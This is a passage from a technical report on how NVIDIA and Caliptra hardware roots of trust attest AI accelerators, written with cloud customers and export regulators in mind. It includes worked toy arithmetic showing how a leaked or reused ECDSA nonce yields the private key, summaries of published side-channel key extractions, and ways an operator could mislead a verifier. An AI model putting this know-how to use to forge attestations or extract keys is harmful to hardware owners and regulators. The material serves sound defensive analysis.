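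3. The driver prepares two pieces of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. It puts these pieces, the first mutable code and the resource manager, in ordinary system memory and waits for the FSP to report that it is ready.
4. The driver sends the FSP a Chain of Trust message. This contains the memory address of the first mutable code, its SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature, along with the location of the GSP's start-up settings.
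5. The FSP copies the first mutable code, checks its signature and starts it.
6. The first mutable code copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
7. The GSP agrees encryption keys with the driver for the session.

The Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues agree on steps 2 to 6, but the documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller" rather than "first mutable code". The procedure was longer on the earlier Ampere generation, where the driver extracted boot code from the graphics card's BIOS and used another processor, SEC2, to start the GSP.

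The driver only delivers the firmware, so the check in step 5 works even if the driver isn't trustworthy. This matters for export enforcement, where the suspected owner controls the driver. In step 5, the FSP copies the firmware from system memory before checking it. The server's software could still swap the firmware in system memory after the check, but this would have no effect because the FSP uses its own copy.

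The public key in step 4 can't be trusted by itself, because an attacker could sign hostile firmware with their own key and send the matching public key in the same message. The signature would then be valid, so the FSP must compare the public key with something the attacker can't change. The kernel developers don't describe this comparison. Caliptra keeps a 384-bit hash of the maker's public keys in fuses for this purpose, and NVIDIA presumably does something similar.

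NVIDIA usually ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, so whoever installs the driver chooses which signed version the GPU loads. An owner may be able to choose an old version, which a verifier can detect only through the measurements.

The FSP also manages settings such as confidential computing mode. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A verifier needs to know the current value, because the stored one may not be in effect yet.

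Gu and colleagues report that the H100 combines a fused secret with some firmware measurements to make its attestation key pair. This follows the DICE pattern. It is unclear which measurements are used, so an outsider can't tell which firmware updates would replace the key pair.

NVIDIA is more exact about its BlueField-3 network card. According to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the fifth certificate in the card's chain contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware settings and first mutable code. The sixth contains a hash of the runtime firmware, and the private key for that certificate signs the card's measurements. If the card derives its keys in the same two steps, patching either the first mutable code or the runtime firmware gives it a new signing key.

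### What the external chip adds

NVIDIA calls the separate chip an external root of trust, and Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. The fullest public explanation of what it does is in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about how the H100's security processors relate to one another. Gu and colleagues say the person answering in the thread is an NVIDIA engineer.

The engineer explains that the chip controls the board's flash memory, where the firmware is stored, and authorises updates to it. The chip can also attest to itself and to the flash memory's contents through a separate management channel. A cloud company can use that channel to check a board without going through the server's operating system.

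The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first. That is reasonable if the threat is a bad update or an intruder on the server, but the FSP's boot ROM seems more important if the threat is the owner. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass a separate security chip, for example by placing a device on the line between that chip and the flash. A root of trust inside the main processor is much harder to bypass, so the external check adds little protection against an owner who can modify the hardware.

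### Which processor holds the identity key

The forum thread also adds to the conflicting evidence about which processor in the GPU performs attestation.

| Evidence | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA conference talk, 2023 | The FSP performs attestation |
| NVIDIA patents | SEC2 performs attestation and alone can use the identity key |
| Certificates from an H100 | The identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM |
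| NVIDIA developer forum | An isolated partition of the GSP's firmware signs the reports |

Some of the conflict may come from treating two jobs as one. The device identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports. One processor could keep the identity key while another signs reports. The forum answer is the most specific about signing and fits the certificates, so the GSP probably signs an H100's reports. But a forum post is informal evidence, and this one doesn't establish which processor can use the identity key.

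The patents are weaker evidence than they look, because companies word patents to cover many possible designs and Gu and colleagues give 2021 as the earliest filing date, before the H100 went on sale. Gu and colleagues still assign attestation to SEC2 in their 2026 conference slides, and they suggest in the paper that NVIDIA moved the work between processors as its designs developed.

The answer may also depend on the GPU generation. The kernel developers describe a boot process without SEC2 for both Hopper and Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell and later GPUs. Both accounts can be true if Blackwell supports two ways of starting.

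If the GSP does sign the reports, the attestation key shares a processor with a large body of firmware that takes instructions from the driver. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that pass from the driver to this firmware. Each is a possible source of flaws, so the key's security depends heavily on the isolation between partitions. In a cloud, the driver runs inside the customer's own confidential virtual machine, and a smuggler can write a driver that sends anything to the firmware.

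NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing a table of which processor can use each key, and whether that processor's firmware can read the key or only have an engine sign with it. The security policy from the H100's government validation may already contain some of this information. Outsiders could also load two versions of the GSP's firmware in turn on one GPU, keeping everything else unchanged, and compare the public keys in the attestation certificates. If the keys differed, that would mean the attestation key is derived partly from the GSP's firmware, so patching the firmware would replace a stolen key. The test wouldn't show where the identity key is held.

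### How Caliptra derives its keys

Caliptra's design answers these questions in public. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022.

When the power comes on, Caliptra's hardware decodes the obfuscated secret from the fuses, uses it to derive the first keys and clears it immediately. The decoded secret and the private keys stay in a closed store called the key vault, and even the boot ROM can refer to them only by a label.

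| Key | What goes into it | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Device secret | The maker |
| Owner's identity key | Device secret and the owner's added bits | Identity key |
| First alias key | The preceding secret, first mutable code, debug state, owner's firmware-signing key | Owner's identity key |
| Runtime alias key | The first alias secret, runtime firmware | First alias key |

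An alias key is a DICE key that represents the chip running particular firmware. Unlocking debug access changes the first alias key, and therefore the runtime key, so a chip in debug mode can't sign as if it were in normal use. The first mutable code also hides its own secret from the runtime firmware, so an attacker who takes over the runtime firmware can't certify a new runtime key with a false hash.

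Caliptra is one block in a larger chip, and it has to measure the rest. Before the chip's other boot code runs a piece of firmware, it sends Caliptra the firmware's hash. The ROM can hold at most eight of these hashes before Caliptra's own runtime firmware starts. If the chip has more, attestation must stay off until the next full restart, because some code could have run without appearing in the report.

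The owner's identity key allows recovery even if a thief copied the device secret before delivery, which firmware updates can't fix. At registration, the owner would normally accept the new key because the factory identity key has certified it, but the thief can use the factory key too, and could certify and submit a forged owner key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to register the key through a process that a remote attacker can't intercept, and afterwards to reject any other owner key that the factory key certifies.

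A chip has only two slots for these added bits, and both may already be used when it is resold. Microsoft engineers have proposed a way to refresh a chip's identity repeatedly without needing many fuses, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk on it for October 2026.

### Versions, audits and products

The newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1, which accepts firmware signatures designed to resist quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware code for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025. The October 2026 conference programme included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware at boot.

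Bryankel (2025) puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post. About 62% of these gates are in the cryptographic engines, the key vault and the circuits that move keys. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, so size is not a serious reason to leave Caliptra out.

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the boot ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware, and records 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. Several notable ones were in the part that lets the rest of the chip use Caliptra's DICE identity. According to the full report (NCC Group, 2023), the auditors had to check public code against an outdated specification because only members of the Trusted Computing Group could access the latest draft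 of the standard for that part.

That audit does not cover code written since, such as the faulty ROM in version 2.1. Bryankel describes continuing reviews by outside firms, including formal verification, which checks mathematically that a circuit has specified properties. These reviews are valuable, but the August 2026 flaw still reached two ROM releases.

It is harder to establish which chips contain Caliptra. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (April 2024) reported that the first would reach the market in 2026. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for server products. In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" without naming a product. In December 2025, the market analysis firm ABI Research found that no company had announced a product line with Caliptra and that NVIDIA was using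 its own roots of trust.

Axiado has built Caliptra into a chip that controls servers and demonstrated it with AMD processors, but that chip isn't an AI accelerator. AMD (2026) lists secure boot among the features of its MI400 GPUs but does not mention Caliptra, so it is unclear whether those GPUs use it. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a company must pass a trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra, so a buyer who needs the design in an accelerator can ask the maker for that audit.

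OpenTitan, the older open-source root of trust, has got further. Google announced in March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production*, that Chromebooks on sale contain an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks* adds that Google was expected to deploy it in data centres later that year. An open design can evidently be mass-produced, though a laptop security chip is much simpler than a GPU.

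### Open and closed designs

The best argument for an open design is that outsiders can check how it protects its keys. Anyone can read how Caliptra derives its alias keys and, in the notice of the August 2026 flaw, which routine was faulty and which versions were affected. Researchers studying the H100, by contrast, intercepted the driver's traffic and studied the patents but couldn't establish which processor signs attestation challenges.

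Publication also helps attackers. The owner of a chip with a faulty Caliptra ROM can read a description of the flaw. A closed design might have hidden the flaw for longer, but secrecy gives weak protection against an owner with years to study the chip. It also keeps out reviewers who might have found the flaw before manufacture. Review before manufacture matters more here than in most software because nobody can patch a boot ROM afterwards.

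Bryankel also argues that a common design lets companies concentrate their effort on strengthening one root of trust. But if most accelerators used the same boot ROM, one flaw in it could affect chips from several makers at once. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute to the design, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

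Public code also doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it, because a maker could manufacture an altered version of a sound published design. CHIPS Alliance excludes the foundry's work and physical countermeasures from the Caliptra specification, and each maker adds its own firmware around Caliptra.

A closed root of trust with a serious outside audit may be enough for a cloud customer, who already relies on the GPU's maker for the rest of the chip. Rival states need more, and Petrie and Aarne want verification hardware to be open source so that each side can look for back doors. They suggest putting this hardware in separate blocks, so that the maker can publish those and keep the rest of the accelerator private. Caliptra, which NVIDIA helped to found, is already close to this arrangement. The states would still have to confirm that the factory built the published design, perhaps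 by opening a random sample of chips and comparing their circuits with it.

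## Signing a challenge and checking the answer

An H100 can answer a challenge once it has started and derived its attestation key. The verifier then runs several checks on the answer. A fake GPU, a replayed report and a GPU with the wrong firmware each fail a different check, so knowing which one failed helps identify the problem.

### How the challenge reaches the GPU

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. SPDM defines how a device presents certificates, signs measurements and sets up an encrypted session. With an H100, the driver sends requests to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU's resources, and the GSP responds.

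1. The driver and the GPU agree on a version of SPDM and on the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
3. The two set up an encrypted session.
4. The verifier picks a fresh random challenge. Intel (2026), which runs an attestation service that covers NVIDIA's GPUs, uses 32 bytes, or 256 bits.
5. The driver puts the challenge into a message called GET_MEASUREMENTS and sends it to the GPU.
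6. The GPU gathers its measurements, signs them together with the request, and replies.
7. The verifier collects the reply from the driver and checks it.

The first three steps happen while the GPU is starting. A verifier can repeat the others whenever it wants a new report.

In step 3, each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public key. Each then combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both sides the same secret. Someone recording the server's data lines sees only the public keys, which aren't enough to compute the secret. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* recommends new temporary keys for every exchange, so that a thief who gets one session's keys can't read the others. The GPU also has to authenticate itself during the exchange. Otherwise, the cloud company's administrator could set up one session with the driver and another with the GPU,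 and read everything the driver and the GPU sent each other.

SPDM also has a CHALLENGE request, which requires a device to prove that it holds its private key. NVIDIA instead builds its GPU reports from the measurements request. The response to that request proves the same thing and also includes the measurements.

### What the GPU signs

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its local verification tool, an attestation report is the GPU's reply to the SPDM measurements request. The verifier also needs the request because the request contains the challenge.

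| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The challenge |
| Measurement records | 64 records, each with a format code, a size and the hash of one component |
| Version block | Identifiers for the driver and firmware versions |
| Signature | A value computed from everything above with the attestation key |

A driver may split its questions across several requests and ask for a signature only in the last one. Under DMTF's specification, the device signs a hash of all the requests and replies, so changing an early reply would invalidate the final signature.

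NVIDIA has said little about what each of the GPU's 64 records covers. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* lists three kinds of content: the VBIOS (firmware stored on the GPU board), the fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads.

NVIDIA gives much more detail about its ConnectX-9 network card. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes 51 numbered records, 31 of which are only placeholders. The other 20 include firmware hashes, version numbers and the status of debug tokens, which unlock extra access to the card. The debug record shows whether anyone has applied a token since the last restart, even if the token is no longer in use. NVIDIA's reference value for this record has every flag clear, so a card fails the check if anyone has applied a token since it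 last restarted.

NVIDIA supplies reference values for 16 of the 20 records. The other four include a hash of settings specific to each card, so no single reference value could be right for all cards. To detect changes in these four records, a verifier has to keep the card's earlier reports and compare them with the new one.

### The signature equation

The GPU signs with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The main step is one equation:

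s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

- n is a large, fixed prime number that everyone knows. "Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.
- d is the private attestation key.
- z is the hash of the data to be signed, treated as a number.
- k is a secret random number that the GPU picks anew for each signature.
- k⁻¹ is the inverse of k, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod n.
- r is a number that the GPU computes from k using the elliptic curve.
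- s is the result. The signature consists of r and s together.

To show the arithmetic with small numbers, let n = 101, d = 37, k = 12 and z = 60, and assume r = 45.

1. Multiply r by d: 45 × 37 = 1,665, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101.
2. Add z: 60 + 49 = 109, which leaves 8.
3. Find the inverse of k. It is 59, because 12 × 59 = 708, which leaves 1.
4. Multiply: 59 × 8 = 472, which leaves 68.

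So s = 68, and the signature is the pair (45, 68).

In a real signature, r comes from a point on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Everyone uses the same starting point, G. The GPU adds k copies of G and takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the result. Its public key, Q, is the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from Q to d.

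The verifier knows r, s, z and Q, and can check the signature without learning d or k, which are 37 and 12 in the toy case. It first finds the inverse of s, which is 52. It multiplies this by z and by r to get 90 and 17 (mod 101), then adds 90 copies of G to 17 copies of Q. Since Q is 37 copies of G, the total is 90 + 17 × 37 = 719 copies of G, which is the same point as 12 copies. The GPU took r from this point, so the signature is valid.

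If someone changes the report and its hash becomes 61, the same calculation gives 64 copies of G. That point has a different horizontal coordinate, so the verifier rejects the signature.

An attacker could break the toy key by trying all 100 possible values of d. NVIDIA's GPUs use a standard curve called P-384, for which n is about 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵. The GPU must also keep k secret and never use it twice, because anyone who learns k can calculate d from a single signature.

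### What each check rules out

To find out which measurements are acceptable, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads a signed reference file for each from NVIDIA. These files, called Reference Integrity Manifests, have their own certificate chains, and the verifier completes each chain with its own copy of the root certificate, as it does for the GPU's chain. A manifest may list several allowed values for a measurement record. The verifier also confirms that the two manifests don't both specify values for the same record.

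The table gives the likeliest deception, or fault, if every other check passes.

| Check | Likely explanation if only this check fails |
|---|---|
| The GPU's certificates lead to the verifier's copy of NVIDIA's root | A program with home-made keys is imitating a GPU |
| NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates | The key was once trustworthy, but NVIDIA has withdrawn its approval, perhaps because the key leaked |
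| The firmware ID in the attestation certificate matches the report | The key belongs to one version of the firmware and the report describes another |
| The report contains this verifier's challenge | Someone is replaying an old report |
| The signature fits the report | Someone changed the report after the GPU signed it |
| The reference files carry valid NVIDIA signatures | Someone altered the list of acceptable measurements |
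| The reference files are for the versions that the GPU reported | The verifier received a genuine file for a different version |
| Every measurement has an allowed value | A genuine GPU has unapproved firmware or unexpected settings |

*Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py* (clauverjat, 2024) is a developer's log of a successful check. The tool checked the GPU's certificates first, then the challenge and the signature, then each reference file, and compared the measurements last. This order is sensible because the measurements can't be trusted until the verifier has confirmed that a genuine GPU signed them.

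The revocation check also needs protection against replay, since an attacker could record a response from NVIDIA's server that marks a certificate as good and resend it after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verification tools return, the verifier therefore sends a nonce with each status request and checks that the signed response contains it.

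The verifier looks up the reference file for whatever version the GPU reports, so a GPU running an old version with a known flaw can pass the measurement check unless NVIDIA has revoked that file's certificate. Customers could easily overlook this weakness. The results include both version numbers, so the hospital should set its own minimum version and reject anything older. It should also check the separate entries for secure boot and debug access.

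The firmware ID check is meant to stop an attacker from using a key stolen from old firmware to sign a report about new firmware. But an attacker with the old key can write anything in the report, so they can combine the old firmware ID, which matches the certificate, with measurement records that falsely indicate the new firmware is running. To prevent this, the verifier must also compare the ID with a reference value. NVIDIA's reference file for the ConnectX-9 contains the card's firmware IDs, but NVIDIA doesn't mention such a comparison in its list of GPU checks.

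### The driver is not in the report

The GPU does not measure the driver, although NVIDIA calls one of its two reference files the driver file. In the forum thread, a user had built and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and was surprised that the GPU still passed. According to the reply, the file covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly.

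A modified driver can't forge a report, because it has no access to the attestation key. It can only block the report or replace it with another one. But it helps set up the encrypted session, so it could leak the session keys and expose the hospital's data.

The security firm CENSUS reached the same conclusion when it tested an H100 in Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) recommends checking the driver through the CPU's attestation instead. The CPU can measure the confidential virtual machine as it starts, and Linux can then compare the driver and other files with known hashes before using them.

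A cloud customer needs two attestations, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. An export regulator can't rely on the CPU's attestation, because the GPU's owner controls the server, so the regulator should trust only what the GPU has signed.

### When a genuine GPU fails

Some Hopper GPUs fail attestation although nobody has tampered with them, because the memory repair described earlier has changed their measurements. NVIDIA introduced the repair to avoid unnecessary returns, and a repaired GPU otherwise works normally. Its certificates, challenge and signature are still valid, and only the last check in the table fails.

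NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and tells customers to upgrade to 550.127.05 or later. The upgrade presumably works because the newer reference file allows the values that a repaired GPU reports. The GPU in clauverjat's log passed with version 550.90.07, which is on the list, so these versions cause problems only for repaired GPUs.

NVIDIA says the failures are not a security vulnerability and advises customers to refer to its notice when discussing them with their security teams. This advice is reasonable, but it could teach staff to dismiss failures, and an attacker who loaded unapproved firmware would cause the same kind of mismatch. A better response is to upgrade the driver and challenge the GPU again. If the GPU still fails, the repair is no longer a good explanation.

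Version 1.0 of the results from NVIDIA's remote service listed the records that didn't match, along with their expected and actual values. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 give only a pass or fail for the whole comparison.

False failures would be a more serious problem for export enforcement. NVIDIA hasn't said how many GPUs have had the repair. If it were one in 200, a company with 20,000 GPUs and an affected driver would see 100 untampered GPUs fail. A regulator who treated each failure as evidence of tampering would waste inspections on them, and a smuggler could use the repair as an excuse. A valid signature from a GPU whose measurements don't match is still good evidence that the chip exists and can answer a challenge, which may be most of what the regulator needs to know.

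### Who runs the checks

Customers can run the verifier themselves or send the GPU's report to a service. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service returns a token, which is a short signed statement of the results. Intel Trust Authority returns a token that covers both an Intel CPU and NVIDIA's GPUs.

| | Local verifier | NVIDIA's service | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the GPU's report | The customer | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, unless Intel uses a local verifier |
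| What the companies learn | NVIDIA sees requests for reference files and certificate status | NVIDIA receives the report, the GPU's identity and an IP address | Intel receives the CPU and GPU evidence; NVIDIA normally receives the GPU evidence |
| What else the customer must trust | Its own copy of the software and any stored data | NVIDIA's service and the key that signs its tokens | Intel's service, and normally NVIDIA's too |

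A local verifier still depends on NVIDIA's reference files and revocation server. Its requests to that server may reveal which GPU is being checked, because each request has to identify a certificate and one of the certificates belongs to a single GPU. NVIDIA also supports local checking on networks with no outside connection, where checking a GPU reveals nothing to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its remote service states that the company collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them once it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. NVIDIA runs the service in a protected environment that can itself be attested, but the introduction doesn't give customers a way to check this.

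NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote option. The label "Most Secure" is fair if the main danger is that an intruder has altered the customer's own verifier, or that the verifier's data is out of date. It is less convincing if the customer is worried about NVIDIA itself or about someone breaking into the service. An attacker who had the service's token-signing key could approve a GPU that doesn't exist, and a customer who saw only the token couldn't tell. A customer who runs the checks locally can at least examine the GPU's own signature.

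The service also makes some decisions that customers might want to make themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, until December 2024 the service passed pre-release drivers, which NVIDIA marks by putting the certificate of their reference file on hold. Customers now have to ask the service to accept them.

Intel's service usually relies on NVIDIA to verify the GPU. Intel checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, checks the signature on the token NVIDIA returns and copies that token's contents into its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no token. Intel can avoid this by using a local GPU verifier, but that still depends on NVIDIA for reference files and certificate status. The main benefit of Intel's service is a single result covering both the CPU and the GPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and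 Yu, 2026) proposes a standard format for such combined results in Microsoft's cloud.

CENSUS found that Intel's combined method did not work in Google's cloud in April 2025, because of compatibility problems. It linked the two attestations itself:

1. The customer sends a challenge to a program in the confidential virtual machine.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate. The CPU then signs a report that contains the challenge and the certificate's hash.
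3. The customer checks the CPU's report and opens an encrypted connection that uses the same certificate. The connection must therefore end inside the virtual machine that the CPU measured.
4. The program picks a second challenge, has the GPU sign it, and sends the customer NVIDIA's token.

The customer doesn't choose the GPU's challenge in this arrangement. A malicious program could reuse an old challenge, so the customer relies on the CPU's report to show that the program is sound.

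CENSUS also warns against accepting a service's verdict without checking the details in the token against the original evidence. A customer who skips this check is trusting the service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug in this part of the process and reported it to Intel. CENSUS also says that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key. A dishonest Intel could therefore sign a false CPU report that would pass every certificate check.

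CENSUS found that attestation mostly worked as intended. Some of the remaining difficulties were practical. For example, installing a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified crashed the virtual machine.

The remote services are probably easier for a hospital that already trusts NVIDIA and Intel. A regulator would do better to run its own verifier and keep the signed reports, which another party could check later. If it relied on tokens instead, it would be trusting the manufacturer's judgement of its own products.

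### From one GPU to a server

Large AI models run on many GPUs at once, and each GPU signs its own report. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe a server with eight B200s, where a customer checks one report from the CPU along with those from the GPUs. They measured speed and assumed the system was secure. With a good configuration, language models ran only 1–3% slower in confidential mode, so lost speed is a weak reason to leave it off.

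Intel accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. In its sample result for B200s, every GPU has signed the same challenge. The result contains a single overall pass or fail and a hash of each GPU's detailed findings, so nobody can swap in findings from elsewhere. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request. An operator with seven sound GPUs and one faulty one could submit only the seven and get a pass, so the customer should count the entries and check each GPU's identity.

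GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, often through switch chips. In the mode that NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, this traffic is unencrypted. A switch with malicious firmware could read it, so the customer has to check the switches too. The B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypts NVLink traffic, so a compromised switch could read much less.

Even if every GPU and switch passes, they might not be connected to one another. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's results has an optional entry that identifies the links from a GPU to its switches. A verifier can compare these identifiers with the switches' own reports. Without a comparison like this, an operator could answer a challenge with genuine reports from other machines.

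### From a server to a rack

In a GB200 rack, which uses Blackwell GPUs, the switches sit in separate trays. Each tray produces six signed reports:

- Five come from security chips beside the management controller, the tray's CPU, a programmable logic chip and the two NVLink switches. Each covers one component's firmware, including the spare copy.
- One comes from the TPM and covers the programs that start the tray's operating system, along with some of its start-up settings.

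All six signatures use the P-384 curve. The management controller, a small computer that administers the tray, can collect the first five reports and pass them to the verifier. It can't forge these reports, because only the security chips can use the keys that sign them. The TPM's report comes through a separate network connection.

A verifier should always send its own challenge. According to NVIDIA, one of the commands for requesting a report makes the challenge optional, and the controller generates one if the verifier doesn't send one. An intruder who had taken over the controller could then return an old report along with its old challenge.

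The verifier compares the reports from the security chips with another set of signed reference files that NVIDIA publishes. These files use a different format from the GPU's, so checking a whole rack takes more than one tool. NVIDIA's December 2025 list of the SPDM commands its network devices support includes signed measurements but not the key exchange (NVIDIA, 2025). A customer can therefore use SPDM to learn what firmware such a device has loaded, but not to set up an encrypted session with it.

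Support for the different generations has grown gradually:

| Service | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's remote service | H100 since July 2023; groups of GPUs and switches since 2024 | Since January 2025 |
| NVIDIA's local tools | Supported | Supported with driver version 575 or later; 580 for the RTX PRO 6000 |
| Intel Trust Authority | Tested with H100; some versions of its software also accept H200 | Tested with B200; some versions also accept B100 |

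The driver requirements for Blackwell come from NVIDIA, whose documentation is partly out of date. NVIDIA still describes one check in its list of GPU checks as accepting only Ampere and Hopper GPUs, but the Blackwell B200s in Intel's sample result pass it.

Intel's combined check does not suit every Blackwell machine. It needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel CPU, and GB200 racks use NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs. A 72-GPU rack would also need nine requests, because each request can cover at most eight GPUs, and the customer would have to combine the results.

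NVIDIA's current command-line tool may be useful to regulators. NVIDIA says the final step, which marks the GPU as ready for work, is necessary only in confidential mode. This suggests that GPUs can also sign reports outside that mode. If so, a smuggler couldn't avoid a challenge by switching confidential mode off.

Much less public evidence is available about Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA has published the record list for the ConnectX-9, the network card in these racks, so a verifier can check that part. As of June 2026, Intel did not list Rubin GPUs among those it had tested. They are also absent from NVIDIA's release notes for its remote service, but the latest entry is from August 2025, before the racks went on sale. A buyer who needs to attest a whole Vera Rubin rack should ask NVIDIA which parts sign reports and whether a verifier can confirm that those parts are connected to each other.

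## Keys that leak through software, side channels and faults

An attacker who copies a GPU's signing key can pass all of the verifier's checks, and may be able to get the key without opening the chip. A software flaw may let a hostile program read the key. A side channel, such as the time the chip takes to sign or the radio waves it gives off, may reveal information about the key. Fault injection, which briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, may make the chip skip the step that protects the key.

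### Firmware flaws

Exploiting a firmware flaw is usually the cheapest way to extract a key. The attacker needs no instruments, and a program that works on one chip should work on every chip with the same firmware. Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access.

AMD's server CPUs contain a small security processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports for confidential virtual machines. Researchers found flaws in its firmware on the first generation of these CPUs, Zen 1, and used them to extract the key that identifies the chip as AMD's. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) explains that a firmware update couldn't repair the damage because the key never changed and nobody could revoke it. AMD later introduced keys that depend on the firmware version, much as DICE keys do.

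The most exposed firmware on an H100 is probably the GSP's, which takes commands from the driver and probably signs the reports. A flaw in that firmware could expose the attestation key only if the firmware can read the key.

### Why one leaked number is fatal

The signing equation, s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n, contains two secrets, the private key d and the random number k. The attacker can get everything else from the report and its signature. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

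d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

The toy signature from earlier had n = 101, z = 60, r = 45 and s = 68. Suppose an attacker learns that k was 12.

1. Multiply s by k: 68 × 12 = 816, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101.
2. Subtract z: 8 − 60 = −52, which is the same as 49 mod 101.
3. Find the inverse of r. It is 9, because 45 × 9 = 405, which leaves 1.
4. Multiply: 9 × 49 = 441, which leaves 37.

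So the private key d is 37. A computer can do the same four steps with a real 384-bit key in a fraction of a second.

Using k twice is just as bad. If the chip used k = 12 again to sign a report with the hash 61, it would get s = 26, and r would again be 45. An attacker could tell from the repeated r that k had been reused. Subtracting one signing equation from the other removes d and leaves k = (60 − 61) ÷ (68 − 26) mod 101. Dividing by 42 means multiplying by its inverse, 89, so k = −89, which is 12 mod 101.

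Attackers can also recover d without learning the whole of any k. If they know that a particular k starts with four zero bits, the signature made with it gives them four bits of information about d. They therefore need at least 64 such signatures to recover a 256-bit key, and at least 96 for a 384-bit key. A mathematical method called lattice reduction then finds the one private key that fits all the signatures.

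### Timing leaks in TPMs

Some TPMs leaked this kind of partial information. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that two widely used models signed slightly faster when k began with zeros. The researchers timed many signatures, kept the fastest and calculated the private key from them.

One model was Intel's firmware TPM, a program that runs on a separate processor in Intel's chipsets. The researchers recovered its 256-bit key in under two minutes, after about 1,300 signatures. On average, about 81 of 1,300 random values of k will begin with at least four zero bits, more than the theoretical minimum of 64. The other model was a separate security chip from STMicroelectronics, and the researchers recovered its key after fewer than 40,000 signatures.

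The researchers also attacked a server that used Intel's TPM to prove its identity to people connecting to a private network. They recovered its key by timing 45,000 connections from another computer on the same local network, without running any program on the server.

Intel traced its leak to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released new firmware in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the problem. STMicroelectronics produced an updated chip, and the researchers confirmed that it resisted their attack.

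The usual defence is constant-time code, which performs the same operations in the same order whatever the value of k. This was already a common requirement for cryptographic software in 2019, but the TPM makers had failed to apply it.

Gu and colleagues found a much less serious timing leak in the H100. The GSP takes noticeably longer to transfer 4,096 bytes than 256 or fewer, so the server's operator might be able to infer the size of a customer's transfers. This reveals nothing about a signing key, but it shows that an operator can time some of the GSP's work, so NVIDIA needs to make sure signing takes the same time for every k.

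### Reading a key from radio waves

A chip's transistors draw current and emit weak electromagnetic waves when they switch. The pattern depends on what the chip is calculating, so an attacker with a probe and an oscilloscope may be able to work out some of the numbers involved.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used such a leak to extract signing keys from Infineon's security chips. The chip has to calculate k⁻¹ for each signature, which Infineon did with a series of divisions. The time each division took depended on the numbers being divided, and these timing differences were visible in the chip's radiation.

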